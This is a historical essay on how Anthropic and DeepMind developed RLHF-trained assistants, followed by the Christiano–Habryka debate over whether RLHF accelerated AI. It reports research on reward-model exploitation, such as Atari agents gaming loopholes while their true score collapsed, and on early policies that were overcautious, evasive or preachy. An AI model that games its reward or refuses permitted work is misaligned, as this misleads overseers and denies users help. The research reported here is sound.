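Few people at OpenAI expected much from the release. Some of the team had wanted a narrower tool, such as one for meetings or coding, while Schulman argued for keeping it general. Liam Fedus, another member of the team, told Heaven that they had not wanted to "oversell it as a big fundamental advance". OpenAI had already trained GPT-4, a much stronger model, and Schulman told Manke, a writer at the University of California, Berkeley, that this was why nobody at the company was very excited about ChatGPT. The 30 or 40 friends and relatives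 who had tested it liked it but didn't rave about it.

According to a press account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice the launch. Others bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It had a million users within five days. Schulman thought it caught on because it was easier to use than earlier models of similar quality and perhaps made things up slightly less often. How much of its success depended on RLHF is still disputed.

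## Anthropic: a general assistant trained on helpfulness and harmlessness

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela, its vice-president of safety and policy, left to found Anthropic in 2021. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* reports that at least nine other OpenAI employees joined them. Several had co-written the papers that led to RLHF on language models.

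| OpenAI paper | Authors who went to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Human preferences in games and robotics, 2017 (with DeepMind) | Dario Amodei, Tom Brown |
| Proposals for debate and amplification, 2018 | Dario Amodei |
| Human preferences on GPT-2, 2019 | Dario Amodei, Tom Brown |
| Summaries from human feedback, 2020 | Dario Amodei |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Dario Amodei, Amanda Askell, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Tom Henighan, Jared Kaplan, Ben Mann, Sam McCandlish |

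Anthropic therefore inherited more of OpenAI's experience with large language models than of its experience with human feedback. Of the nine people who wrote the 2020 paper on summaries, only Amodei moved to Anthropic. Anthropic's researchers wrote their own version of PPO, followed the published procedure for summaries, and admitted in 2022 that they had little experience using reinforcement learning on large models. However, four current or former OpenAI researchers, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Jacob Hilton and Jeff Wu, commented on a draft of their main RLHF paper.

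The company's first funding round raised $124 million. Anthropic named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the lead investor, and listed integrating human feedback into AI development among its research aims. Other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the second round, when Anthropic had about 40 staff. According to a wiki page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, that round raised $580 million. Anthropic announced the second round in April 2022, the same month it published its main RLHF paper, so the first round probably paid for that research. The money allowed Anthropic to pretrain its own large models.

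### Prompts, imitation and reward models

Anthropic began with the simplest methods. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues set out to build a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and tested several techniques on seven models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

The simplest technique was a prompt of about 4,600 words, containing 14 invented conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. A model given this prompt tends to continue in the same manner. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a harmful request, but the models often avoided harmful behaviour anyway.

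A long prompt takes up space and computing power in every conversation. The team therefore trained models to behave as if they had already read it, which they called context distillation. The loss is

loss = KL( p₀(X|C) ‖ p(X) )

Here C is the prompt, X is some other text, p₀ is the original model and p is the model in training. For example, if the prompt is a list of the numbers from 1 to 63, the original model predicts 64 next when given the list. Context distillation trains the new model to predict 64 without the list, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on the list would only train it to assign higher probability to such lists.

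Askell and colleagues then compared imitation with reward modelling. They trained one model to imitate the better answer in each pair and another to give the better answer a higher score. They tested both models on picking the better answer in new pairs. The imitation model picked the answer to which it assigned the higher probability.

The reward model did much better than the imitation model on tasks where quality is a matter of degree, including the comparisons of summaries that OpenAI had released. The two did about equally well on tasks with only right and wrong answers, such as whether code passes its tests. An imitation model can learn from every correct program. But when summaries range from poor to excellent, it must either ignore most of the data or copy a lot of mediocre work, while a reward model can learn from every pair of summaries.

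This is some evidence against Christiano's view that imitation worked nearly as well as RLHF, since most requests to an assistant have better and worse answers instead of one correct answer. But the test measured how well models recognise good answers, not how well they write them, and it involved no reinforcement learning.

The team also found a way to get more out of a small number of human comparisons. Before training the reward model on them, they trained it on millions of pairs from public websites. These paired popular posts with less popular ones on Stack Exchange and Reddit, and vandalized Wikipedia pages with the versions after someone removed the vandalism. This extra stage clearly helped models with more than about a billion parameters when only 500 pairs were available for the final task, but it helped less with 5,000 pairs.

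Training the reward model to label posts as good or bad worked better than training it to rank them. On average, accuracy on the final task was 5 percentage points higher with 500 pairs and 2 points higher with 5,000. The researchers suspected that a model trained to rank Reddit comments must unlearn part of that ranking before it can judge anything else.

### Two kinds of conversation

Bai, Jones and colleagues added reinforcement learning in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). A crowdworker typed a message, saw two answers, picked one and continued the conversation from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

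In some conversations, crowdworkers asked the model for help with any text-only task and picked the more helpful and honest answer. In others they did red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. They tried to get harmful answers from the model, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic mostly let them decide what counted as helpful or harmful.

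| Stage | Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A model with the prompt distilled into it | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The answer an early reward model scored highest, usually out of 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | Models trained with RLHF | 22,000 | None |

About 80 percent of the data came from Mechanical Turk and the rest from Upwork. OpenAI had selected labellers who agreed with its researchers, whereas Anthropic spot-checked how well its workers wrote and how varied their conversations were. It hoped that a large and diverse set of judgements would make up for errors in individual ones.

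On a sample of about 320 comparisons, crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the labellers on OpenAI's summaries project. The largest reward model's choices matched the researchers' slightly more often than the crowdworkers' did, even though it was trained on crowdworkers' judgments, presumably because some of their individual errors cancelled out. OpenAI's close supervision of labellers may therefore have been less essential than its experience with summaries suggested, at least for conversation.

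Some errors in crowdworkers' judgments do not cancel out, because many workers make the same ones. Anthropic told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but the workers often preferred answers with web links that did not work. The reward model's worst mistakes on a separate test came from the same weakness, as it scored well-written but misleading answers higher than honest admissions of ignorance.

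### Retraining every week

In the online stage, Anthropic trained the best policy it could, had crowdworkers talk to it and choose between responses, added those choices to the data, and trained a new reward model and policy from scratch. Anthropic repeated this roughly every week for about five weeks.

The aim was to correct a weakness of the reward model. It had been trained on few very good answers, so its scores were least reliable for the kind of answer that a well-trained policy produces. Better policies supplied better answers to compare, but these were also harder to tell apart. The final reward model predicted crowdworkers' choices 74 percent of the time on the base data, 70 percent on the rejection-sampling data and 67 percent on the online data.

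To test whether fresh data helped regardless of the amount of data, the researchers trained two policies on about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons each. One set came entirely from the base stage, and the other came equally from all three stages. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on data from all three stages. The comparison may slightly overstate the benefit of fresh data, because Bai and colleagues thought the quality of their crowdworkers had probably improved during the project.

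The result fits the 2017 finding that people must keep giving feedback during training. Weekly rounds were a compromise between the continuous labelling in OpenAI's 2019 project and the large batches in its 2020 project.

### Reward and distance from the starting model

The team trained policies with PPO and a KL penalty whose coefficient was only 0.001. The KL divergence was typically below 100, so the penalty usually stayed below 0.1, and the researchers thought it might be unnecessary.

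They also found a regularity in how policies improve. For much of training, the gain in reward was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the model it started from:

reward gain ≈ k × √KL

If a policy has gained 1 point at a KL divergence of 4 from the initial policy, then k is 0.5, and a gain of 2 points requires a divergence of about 16. Each further point requires a larger increase in divergence than the one before.

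Bai and colleagues explained this with an approximation for small changes. Let δ be the size of the change to the policy. The KL divergence is zero when δ is zero and rises in either direction, so for small changes it grows in proportion to δ². The gain in reward grows in proportion to δ, because nobody had optimised the starting model for reward and some small change will improve it. If KL ≈ aδ² and the gain ≈ bδ, then the gain ≈ (b/√a) × √KL.

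The pattern could help developers predict how far a policy must drift to reach a given reward. The researchers also speculated, but did not test, that RLHF might only make the policy favour things it could already do while the pattern holds, and teach it new skills after that.

Stiennon and colleagues had used human judgements to detect over-optimisation. Anthropic tried a test that needed no new labels. It split its comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. It then trained a policy against one reward model and scored it with the other. The two models gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for training gave higher scores. Larger reward models were more robust to over-optimisation. The test can miss errors that both reward models share.

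### When refusal is the easiest answer

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A reward model trained on only one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other, as one would expect if the more helpful answer to a harmful request is usually also the more harmful one.

Early policies were far too cautious, and some recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. A policy can score very well on harmful requests by recognising and declining them, which is much easier to learn than being useful. The policies therefore became too good at declining before they had become good at helping.

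Anthropic's method of collecting data made this worse. In red-teaming conversations, crowdworkers always continued from the more harmful answer, so the conversations grew steadily more harmful. The reward model's training data therefore contained many examples of what to avoid but few thoughtful replies to harmful requests, such as explaining why a request is harmful or trying to talk the user out of it. Bai and colleagues likened the behaviour they wanted to a hostage negotiator's. They advised other groups to have people pick the better answer instead, and reduced the problem in their own models by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

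Larger reward models handled both goals better. When the team gave harmlessness ten times its normal weight in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4 percent for the smallest model and 1.5 percent for the largest.

### Did RLHF make the models less able?

RLHF made models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters worse at standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. After RLHF, the two largest models, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, scored higher when the prompt contained no examples and about the same when it contained some. RLHF also improved large models that Anthropic had already trained on computer code, even though the feedback contained almost no code. The gain was modest, and a prompt with a few examples helped slightly more.

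OpenAI's InstructGPT lost some ability even though it was a much larger model, so size alone cannot explain Anthropic's result. The two teams used mostly different tests, and InstructGPT's lasting losses were in reading comprehension and translation. Both companies' large models improved on HellaSwag, which both teams used. Anthropic's claim that large models lose almost no ability from RLHF is reasonable for the tests it ran, but it doesn't show that OpenAI could have avoided its losses.

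### Two similar projects, weeks apart

Anthropic published its paper in April 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI's InstructGPT paper. Both teams fitted a reward model to comparisons and trained a policy with PPO, but they did almost everything else differently.

| | InstructGPT | Anthropic's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts for reinforcement learning | Customers' requests | 137,000 from crowdworkers' conversations and 369,000 written by a language model |
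| Before reinforcement learning | Imitation of human-written answers | Context distillation |
| Largest reward model used | 6 billion parameters | 52 billion parameters |
| Fresh comparisons | Possible, but most came from earlier models | Roughly weekly in the last stage |
| Harmful requests | Labellers put helpfulness first in training | Separate red-teaming data |
| Protection against lost abilities | Pretraining text mixed in | None |

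Anthropic is unlikely to have copied InstructGPT. Its December 2021 paper showed the chat interface with two answers and mentioned collecting feedback through it, a month before OpenAI announced the InstructGPT models. But both projects followed OpenAI's 2020 work on summaries, so their similarity is weak evidence that the idea would have emerged without OpenAI.

Anthropic's main additions were training for harmlessness, measuring how it conflicts with helpfulness, and retraining weekly on new human feedback. It also showed that a general assistant could be trained without people first writing example answers. Because Anthropic had no customers, crowdworkers supplied the requests. Its result therefore makes OpenAI's customer prompts look less necessary, though the crowdworkers may have asked for different things than paying customers would.

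### Data that others could use

Anthropic put its helpfulness comparisons online with the paper and promised to release the harmlessness data later. The researchers had benefited from OpenAI's release of its comparisons of summaries and wanted such releases to become standard practice. They argued that developers should keep alignment data separate from commercial data, so that customers' privacy would not be a reason for secrecy.

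OpenAI's earlier release covered only summaries. With Anthropic's data, an outside group could train a reward model for general conversation without first building a chatbot good enough for crowdworkers to talk to. The group also did not need a model as large as Anthropic's. Nearly all the answers in the data came from models with 52 billion parameters. In Anthropic's experiments, policies more than fifty times smaller still improved when trained with reward models based on those answers, although the researchers had expected much smaller policies to struggle.

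A separate Anthropic paper, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), released a dataset of 38,961 attempts to provoke harmful responses from Anthropic's models. It found that among models trained with RLHF, larger ones were harder to provoke. Size made no clear difference for plain models, prompted models, or models that used rejection sampling.

### Written principles in place of harmlessness labels

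Anthropic's next method addressed the evasive answers. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced people's judgements of harm with those of a language model that applied a short list of written principles, which they called a constitution. One principle was to choose the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The researchers wrote 16 principles for each of the two stages and acknowledged choosing them in an ad hoc way.

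In the first stage, Anthropic gave harmful requests to a model trained only to be helpful. When asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model might recommend an app. Anthropic then showed the model a principle and had it criticise and rewrite its answer. The new answer might explain that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and could be illegal. The model repeated the criticism and rewriting four times with randomly chosen principles. Anthropic then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

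The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten answers were usually less harmful. Large models did almost as well when they rewrote answers without criticising them first.

The second stage is ordinary RLHF except that a language model makes the harmlessness comparisons instead of people. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to a harmful request. Another language model, given both answers and a randomly chosen principle, assigns each answer a probability of being the better one. The reward model trains on these probabilities together with human comparisons for helpfulness.

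The reward model learns from the probabilities themselves. If p is the probability that the first answer is better, and d is the difference between the two scores, the loss is

loss = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d)

When p is 0.8, the loss is smallest when σ(d) is also 0.8, which means the difference in scores, d, is about 1.39. If the label only recorded which response won, p would be 1 and training would keep pushing the scores apart. In one version, the judging model reasoned step by step before it answered, which made it almost certain every time. The team limited its probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent, so the ideal difference was never more than about 0.41. Without the limit, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

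The judging model generated 182,831 harmlessness comparisons. People still supplied all 135,296 helpfulness comparisons and 42,496 of the harmful requests. They also wrote the principles and the examples that showed the models how to apply them.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and it was almost never evasive. But if trained too long, it could become preachy or add stock phrases assuring users that they were valued.

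The comparison was not quite fair to human feedback. For these tests, Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer an answer that explained its objections to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The people who supplied the older harmlessness labels had received no such instruction, and their choices had probably taught the reward model to favour evasion. Human labels collected under the new instruction might have worked as well as written principles. The principles would still have had a practical advantage, since a developer can change a sentence and generate new comparisons without hiring anyone.

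Constitutional AI still depended on RLHF, because the model that wrote and revised the first answers had learned to be helpful from human comparisons. Bai and colleagues expected that a pretrained model with extensive prompting could eventually work without those comparisons, but they left this to future work.

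## DeepMind after 2017: the same starting point, a later product

DeepMind, the London laboratory owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, co-wrote the 2017 paper with OpenAI. By the time ChatGPT came out, DeepMind had built Sparrow, an assistant trained on human feedback, but had not released it. Since the two companies started from the same method, what they did differently may explain why OpenAI had a product first.

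### Demonstrations added to comparisons

The two companies published a second joint paper in November 2018. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tried to fix two weaknesses of the 2017 method. An agent that explores at random may never reach the interesting parts of a game, so it learns little from people's comparisons of its clips. Comparisons also provide only a few hundred bits of information per hour of a person's time.

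The team therefore started with recordings of an expert game tester. The agent first learned to imitate the recordings, then continued with reinforcement learning against a reward model fitted to comparisons. In some runs the team added comparisons without any human work by assuming that any clip of the tester was better than any clip of the barely trained agent. The first 500 pairs contained 1,000 clips of the agent, so matching each with a clip of the tester gave 1,000 more comparisons.

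Recordings take much less time than comparisons. The five recordings of Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which an agent rarely finds a reward by chance, last about 20 minutes in total. The full set of 6,800 comparisons would take a person about nine hours. In most of the experiments, though, a program made the comparisons from the game's score.

The researchers tested the method on nine Atari games. It beat pure imitation in seven of them according to the paper's abstract, but in eight, all except Private Eye, according to its results section. It played better than people in Pong and Enduro. Agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Adding the recordings to the comparisons typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

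Human comparisons worked better than the program's only in Beamrider, and clearly worse in three games. In Montezuma's Revenge, contractors marked down clips in which the character died, which the game's score does not penalise, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain by missing the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. The contractors also made mistakes in 5 to 10 percent of their answers. The 2017 team had assumed that 10 percent of answers were random, which implies an error rate of about 5 percent, since half of random answers are right.

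Ibarz and colleagues then took reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them, and trained new agents against them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents learned to exploit loopholes, and their predicted reward rose sharply while their true score collapsed. The 2017 team had seen a similar failure, but with a reward model that had learned only from an untrained agent's behaviour. These reward models had learned from comparisons throughout a successful run, and new agents could still exploit their errors. The researchers found lasting exploitation only when the feedback had stopped, which is good evidence that continued feedback matters, at least in games where people can see when something has gone wrong.

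OpenAI also used imitation followed by reinforcement learning against a reward model when it trained models to write summaries in 2020. It certainly knew of the Atari paper, which Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei had co-written while both were at OpenAI. But the order was not new, since the first published version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had also started by imitating people.

### Assistants that help people judge

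Also in November 2018, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) turned the method into a research agenda for DeepMind. The agenda depends on the assumptions that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it.

Some results are too hard for a person to judge alone. Examples include machine code, a large corporate network and the effects of putting a new gene into an ecosystem. For these cases the agenda proposed recursive reward modelling:

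1. People train a first agent on a task they can judge without help.
2. That agent helps them judge the results of a harder task, and they train a second agent on these assisted judgements.
3. The second agent helps with a harder task still, and so on.

Suppose people want to train an agent to write fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every judgement would be far too slow, so other agents summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing the novel, and people can train agents to do them with ordinary reward modelling.

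The agenda borrowed an analogy from Irving's work on debate to argue that the approach could go far. Ordinary reward modelling resembles a statement of the form

∃x φ(x)

The agent proposes some x, and the person checks whether it is good, which is what φ(x) means. With one assistant, the statement becomes

∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

In this version, the agent proposes x, the assistant replies with y, such as a possible objection, and the person judges x in light of y. Each further level of assistance adds another alternation of "there is" and "for all". Nearly every statement mathematicians care about can be written with a finite number of these alternations, so in principle the approach could cover a very wide range of tasks.

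The analogy assumes that the assistants do their jobs well. If the plot-checking agent overlooks contradictions, the novel-writing agent can learn that contradictions are not penalized, and it may repeat this fault when it later helps to judge other work. Leike and colleagues left open whether such errors would build up or could be damped. They also called the exploitation of reward models possibly the greatest weakness of the approach, and warned that their agenda was not guaranteed to work.

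Their examples of success came from small grid worlds, Atari games and simulated robots. They cited the Heidelberg group's work applying the idea to translation, but reported no experiments with language.

### Leike and Irving change places

Jan Leike and Irving had co-written the Atari paper from opposite sides, and by early 2021 each had joined the other's company.

Leike's agenda, recursive reward modelling, was close to what OpenAI was already doing. It is a form of Christiano's amplification that uses reward modelling in place of imitation, and before Christiano left, OpenAI's team had begun to study tasks in which people need help from AI. Leike's move to OpenAI therefore probably did not change the team's direction much, though he then led the InstructGPT project with Ryan Lowe.

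Irving brought more that was new to DeepMind, because he had already led work on RLHF with language models. There he co-wrote the papers on GopherCite and Sparrow, DeepMind's two feedback-trained language systems of 2022. Both papers list debate, his earlier proposal, as a direction for future work. It is unclear whether DeepMind would have built these systems without him, since OpenAI had published its methods by then.

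### GopherCite: answers with quotations

A person comparing two factual answers often cannot tell which is true without looking it up. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) made checking easier by training a model, GopherCite, to support each answer with an exact quotation from a web page. GopherCite is based on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. It passes a question to Google Search and reads the results.

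The training followed OpenAI's papers of 2017, 2019 and 2020, with some changes. For supervised fine-tuning, the team used answers generated by Gopher instead of answers written by people. They prompted Gopher with a few examples, had it generate tens of thousands of answers, and kept about 5,000 that contractors rated highly. The reward model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 33,242 rated pairs of answers. Its input was limited to what the raters saw, which was the question, the answer and the quotation. For reinforcement learning, the team used advantage actor-critic, the algorithm from the 2017 Atari experiments, with a KL penalty.

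Raters checked whether each answer was plausible and whether its quotation supported it. The team used factual questions that people had typed into Google and requests for explanations from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five".

| Version of GopherCite | Factual questions: plausible and supported | Explanations: plausible and supported |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, first answer | 50% | 36% |
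| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 61% | 46% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, best of 64 | 80% | 58% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (factual) or 16 (explanations) | 75% | 67% |

In the last two rows, the system wrote many answers and the reward model picked one. This helped more than reinforcement learning did, and on factual questions the best version used no reinforcement learning at all. Each test had only about 120 questions, so a gap of five points means little. The reward model was clearly useful either way, but picking from 64 answers requires generating all 64 for every question, whereas reinforcement learning adds no computation after training.

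GopherCite could also reply "I don't know" when the reward model scored its best answer below a threshold. When it attempted only 70 percent of the questions, more than 90 percent of its factual answers and 80 percent of its explanations were plausible and supported.

A supported answer can still be false, because the quoted page may be wrong or describe a fictional world. GopherCite's training did not improve its performance on the TruthfulQA test.

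### Sparrow: a separate model of broken rules

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues extended this work to conversation in September 2022 with *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. Their dialogue agent, Sparrow, was based on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and could search the web and show its evidence.

The team divided good behaviour into 23 short rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice" and "Do not make statements which are threatening". In one task, raters picked the best of several replies. In another, they tried to make Sparrow break one assigned rule, then recorded whether it had.

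Data from these tasks trained two kinds of reward model. One scored replies by how much people would like them. The other took a conversation and the text of a rule, and estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken that rule. Because the rule was part of the input, one model could handle all 23 rules. Anthropic had trained a single reward model on all its feedback, so its developers could not adjust the relative importance of different harms afterwards. With separate judgements for each rule, a developer can change how much each rule counts without collecting new data.

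When choosing among eight candidate replies, Sparrow combined the scores as

R = σ(r − r_avg) × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here r is the preference score, r_avg is the average preference score, σ is the logistic function, and each p is the probability that the reply follows a given rule. With two rules, a reply whose preference score is 1 above average and whose probabilities are 0.9 and 0.4 has an R of 0.73 × 0.6, or about 0.44. A reply with an average preference score and probabilities of 0.95 for both rules ranks higher, with an R of 0.5 × 0.95, or about 0.48. In reinforcement learning, the team put the preference score and the average rule score on a common scale and added them, along with small programmed rewards for valid and concise replies.

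Specific rules made the judgements more reliable. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, raters reached 0.53 when asked about specific harms and 0.37 when asked whether a conversation was harmful in general. A classifier given the rules also did better with half the training data than a general one did with all of it.

Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8 percent of conversations in which people tried to make it do so. When it gave evidence, raters found the answer plausible and supported 78 percent of the time. But it improved little on some rules, including those against stereotypes, insults and medical advice. The team had collected less data on these to protect the raters, and Sparrow often found web pages that supported the forbidden reply. Reinforcement learning also increased Sparrow's reliance on stereotypes in tests with ambiguous questions, partly because Sparrow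 became less willing to say it didn't know.

### Why the product came later

GopherCite appeared two and a half years after OpenAI's first paper on RLHF with language models, probably in part because the two labs chose different domains. DeepMind's 2018 experiments used Atari, where a known score let the researchers measure success and replace most human judgements with a program's. OpenAI had tried text by mid-2017 and had a team working on it in 2018. Leike and colleagues at DeepMind were also interested in language, and wanted agents that could answer emails and write novels. The difference in domain is well documented, but its effect on the timing is an inference.

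The timing of large language models only partly explains why DeepMind's product came later. Menick and colleagues wrote that having a model generate its own training examples had only recently become viable, and cited GPT-3 and Gopher. This explains how they built GopherCite, but it doesn't show that DeepMind had to wait. OpenAI had started with a version of GPT-2 less than a three-hundredth the size of Gopher, and people could have written the examples at greater expense. The timing also doesn't explain why DeepMind didn't release Sparrow to the public after describing it two months before ChatGPT's launch.

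The best evidence for that last step concerns release policy. Before ChatGPT existed, Glaese and colleagues wrote that their rules needed substantial expansion and refinement before real-world use. They had chosen dialogue partly to prepare for using conversation to supervise other AI systems, a research aim that did not require a public launch.

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, gave similar reasons after ChatGPT's success. In Time's *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution* (2023), he argued against "moving fast and breaking things". He told Fulterer (2023), in *Deepmind founder Demis Hassabis*, that Google and DeepMind were also researching such systems but had not released them for testing, and that chatbots' false answers remained a serious problem. By then he had an obvious interest in attributing the late product to caution, so the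 earlier statement in the Sparrow paper is stronger evidence.

Commercial motives are harder to establish. OpenAI was already selling access to its models, while DeepMind had worked mainly as a research institute, as The Decoder noted. DeepMind may have felt less pressure to turn Sparrow into a product, and Google may have worried about its search business, but both explanations are conjecture. Hassabis told Fulterer that he had not expected ChatGPT to go viral, so DeepMind may not have thought it was giving up much by waiting.

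ChatGPT's success changed the plans for Sparrow. According to The Independent, Hassabis said in January 2023 that Sparrow might go into a private beta that year. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February. Hassabis later told Time that DeepMind had never released Sparrow as a stand-alone model but had reused what it learned about making models follow rules.

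## Would others have done it anyway?

Paul Christiano published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* on 25 January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's release, and ChatGPT's success dominated the argument in the comments. His main critic there was Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the discussion site where the essay appeared. Both men worried about catastrophic risks from AI, but they disagreed about whether work meant to make AI safer had instead sped up the race to build it. The answer depends largely on how soon other people would have done the same work.

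### "Sooner or later"

Christiano believed that RLHF was "definitely going to be done sooner or later". His group did it before it was commercially important, and he thought companies would have adopted it once it was. He thought somebody was bound to try it, so the most likely world without RLHF was one where cruder techniques worked just as well.

Christiano thought, for example, that John Schulman, whose team he credited with building ChatGPT, would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning, had turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded, and had taste in methods similar to Christiano's.

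Habryka replied that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up an RLHF pipeline by the time ChatGPT came out. He left out Anthropic because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He wrote that the others had a year and a half after GPT-3 to do so, but they had nearly two and a half years, which makes his point stronger. He also objected to the example of Schulman, who was himself concerned about safety. Habryka thought Schulman would have left RLHF alone if someone had argued forcefully that it would remove an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted this because he believed Schulman wanted to make useful things.

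Even if Christiano was right about Schulman, the example proves little about institutions, because Schulman also worked at OpenAI. He might have made Christiano's team unnecessary, but he would not have made OpenAI unnecessary.

DeepMind is a partial exception to Habryka's claim, since it had trained GopherCite and Sparrow on human feedback before ChatGPT. But DeepMind had co-written the 2017 paper and hired Geoffrey Irving from OpenAI, so it is hardly more independent than Anthropic. The groups around Kreutzer, Jaques and Böhm each had some parts of the method for text, and Deep TAMER used a deep reward model, but none of them had a large language model to train.

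Google's chatbot LaMDA is probably the most informative case. Google described it in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT. Crowdworkers rated LaMDA's replies, and the team trained the model to predict those ratings, then used the predictions to discard unsafe replies and rank the rest. Google had therefore built something like a reward model, but had not used it for reinforcement learning. This makes it very likely that others would eventually have developed RLHF, though a delay of a year or more still seems plausible.

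### From $10 billion to a few weeks

Habryka first estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. He attributed most of this effect to RLHF. Christiano called the figure unreasonable. GPT-3, better chips, Microsoft's willingness to invest and Google's early caution had also affected spending, and he thought that crediting each of them on this scale would add up to many times the total.

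Habryka then showed his working. He guessed that total AI investment in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, that it could vary by about half from year to year, and that half of this variation depended on which products took off:

0.5 × 0.5 × $200 billion = $50 billion

0.5 × 0.5 × $500 billion = $125 billion

For ChatGPT to account for $10 billion, it had to explain between 8 and 20 percent of the product-related variation. He found this easy to believe because ChatGPT was the most successful AI product so far. When UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

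Another commenter thought the totals were inflated. At $900,000 per worker for salary and equipment, a large technology company that invested $50 billion in a year would be paying for about 55,000 people, when such companies employed only 100,000 to 200,000 in all. The commenter guessed that the major companies would invest about $50 billion between them. That would make $10 billion a fifth of their investment, which is a much bolder claim.

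Christiano had not realised how broadly Habryka was counting. As an increase of 2 to 5 percent in a very large total, he was happy to accept the $10 billion. He also withdrew part of his objection about adding up causes. If many independent factors affect investment, their variances add up, but their effects do not. A hundred factors that each move investment by $10 billion in either direction produce a typical variation of

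√(100 × 10²) = $100 billion

so ChatGPT could have had a $10 billion effect without crowding out the other causes.

They then converted the money into time, measured by how much earlier artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. AGI is AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people.

| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in investment due to ChatGPT | Accepts 2–5% | About $10 billion |
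| How much sooner AGI arrives because OpenAI released ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| Share of ChatGPT's impact due to RLHF | Small | At least half |
| How much sooner powerful AI arrives because of Christiano's own work, 2017–2020 | A few days | No figure |

Habryka's figure was higher partly because he expected the new money to go more directly towards AGI than most AI spending does. He therefore multiplied its effect by three to five, though he said he was very unsure of the number. He gave some weight to the possibility that ChatGPT had changed the race between companies much more drastically. He also worried about a contest between Microsoft and Google, because he considered them less careful than the existing AGI laboratories and thought their involvement would make regulation harder. Someone else replied that large companies often welcome regulation because they can afford the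 costs and smaller rivals can't.

The estimates in weeks are for the release of ChatGPT, and RLHF accounts for only part of them. Attributing half of Habryka's estimate to RLHF gives 4 to 8 weeks, or more if its share was above half. Christiano thought that a ChatGPT trained only on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect, so RLHF would account for little of his 1 to 4 weeks.

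His "few days" comes from a footnote he added to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* long afterwards. He guessed that he was among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI between 2017 and 2020, but not the top ten, and that he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent. Three tenths of a percent of four years is a little over four days. The estimate covers his part in OpenAI's early language-model training as well as RLHF.

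All these figures are guesses, as both men said, but they are closer to each other than the tone of the exchange suggests. The main remaining disagreement was about how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT.

### Less credit, less blame

If others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano deserves less blame and less credit for his work, which brought both the benefits and the harm forward. If the method would have arrived two years later without OpenAI's team, safety researchers gained two years of experience with it and companies gained two years of better products. If the delay would have been only two months, both gains were smaller. The work matters less if RLHF was inevitable, but that wouldn't make it beneficial if it was harmful overall.

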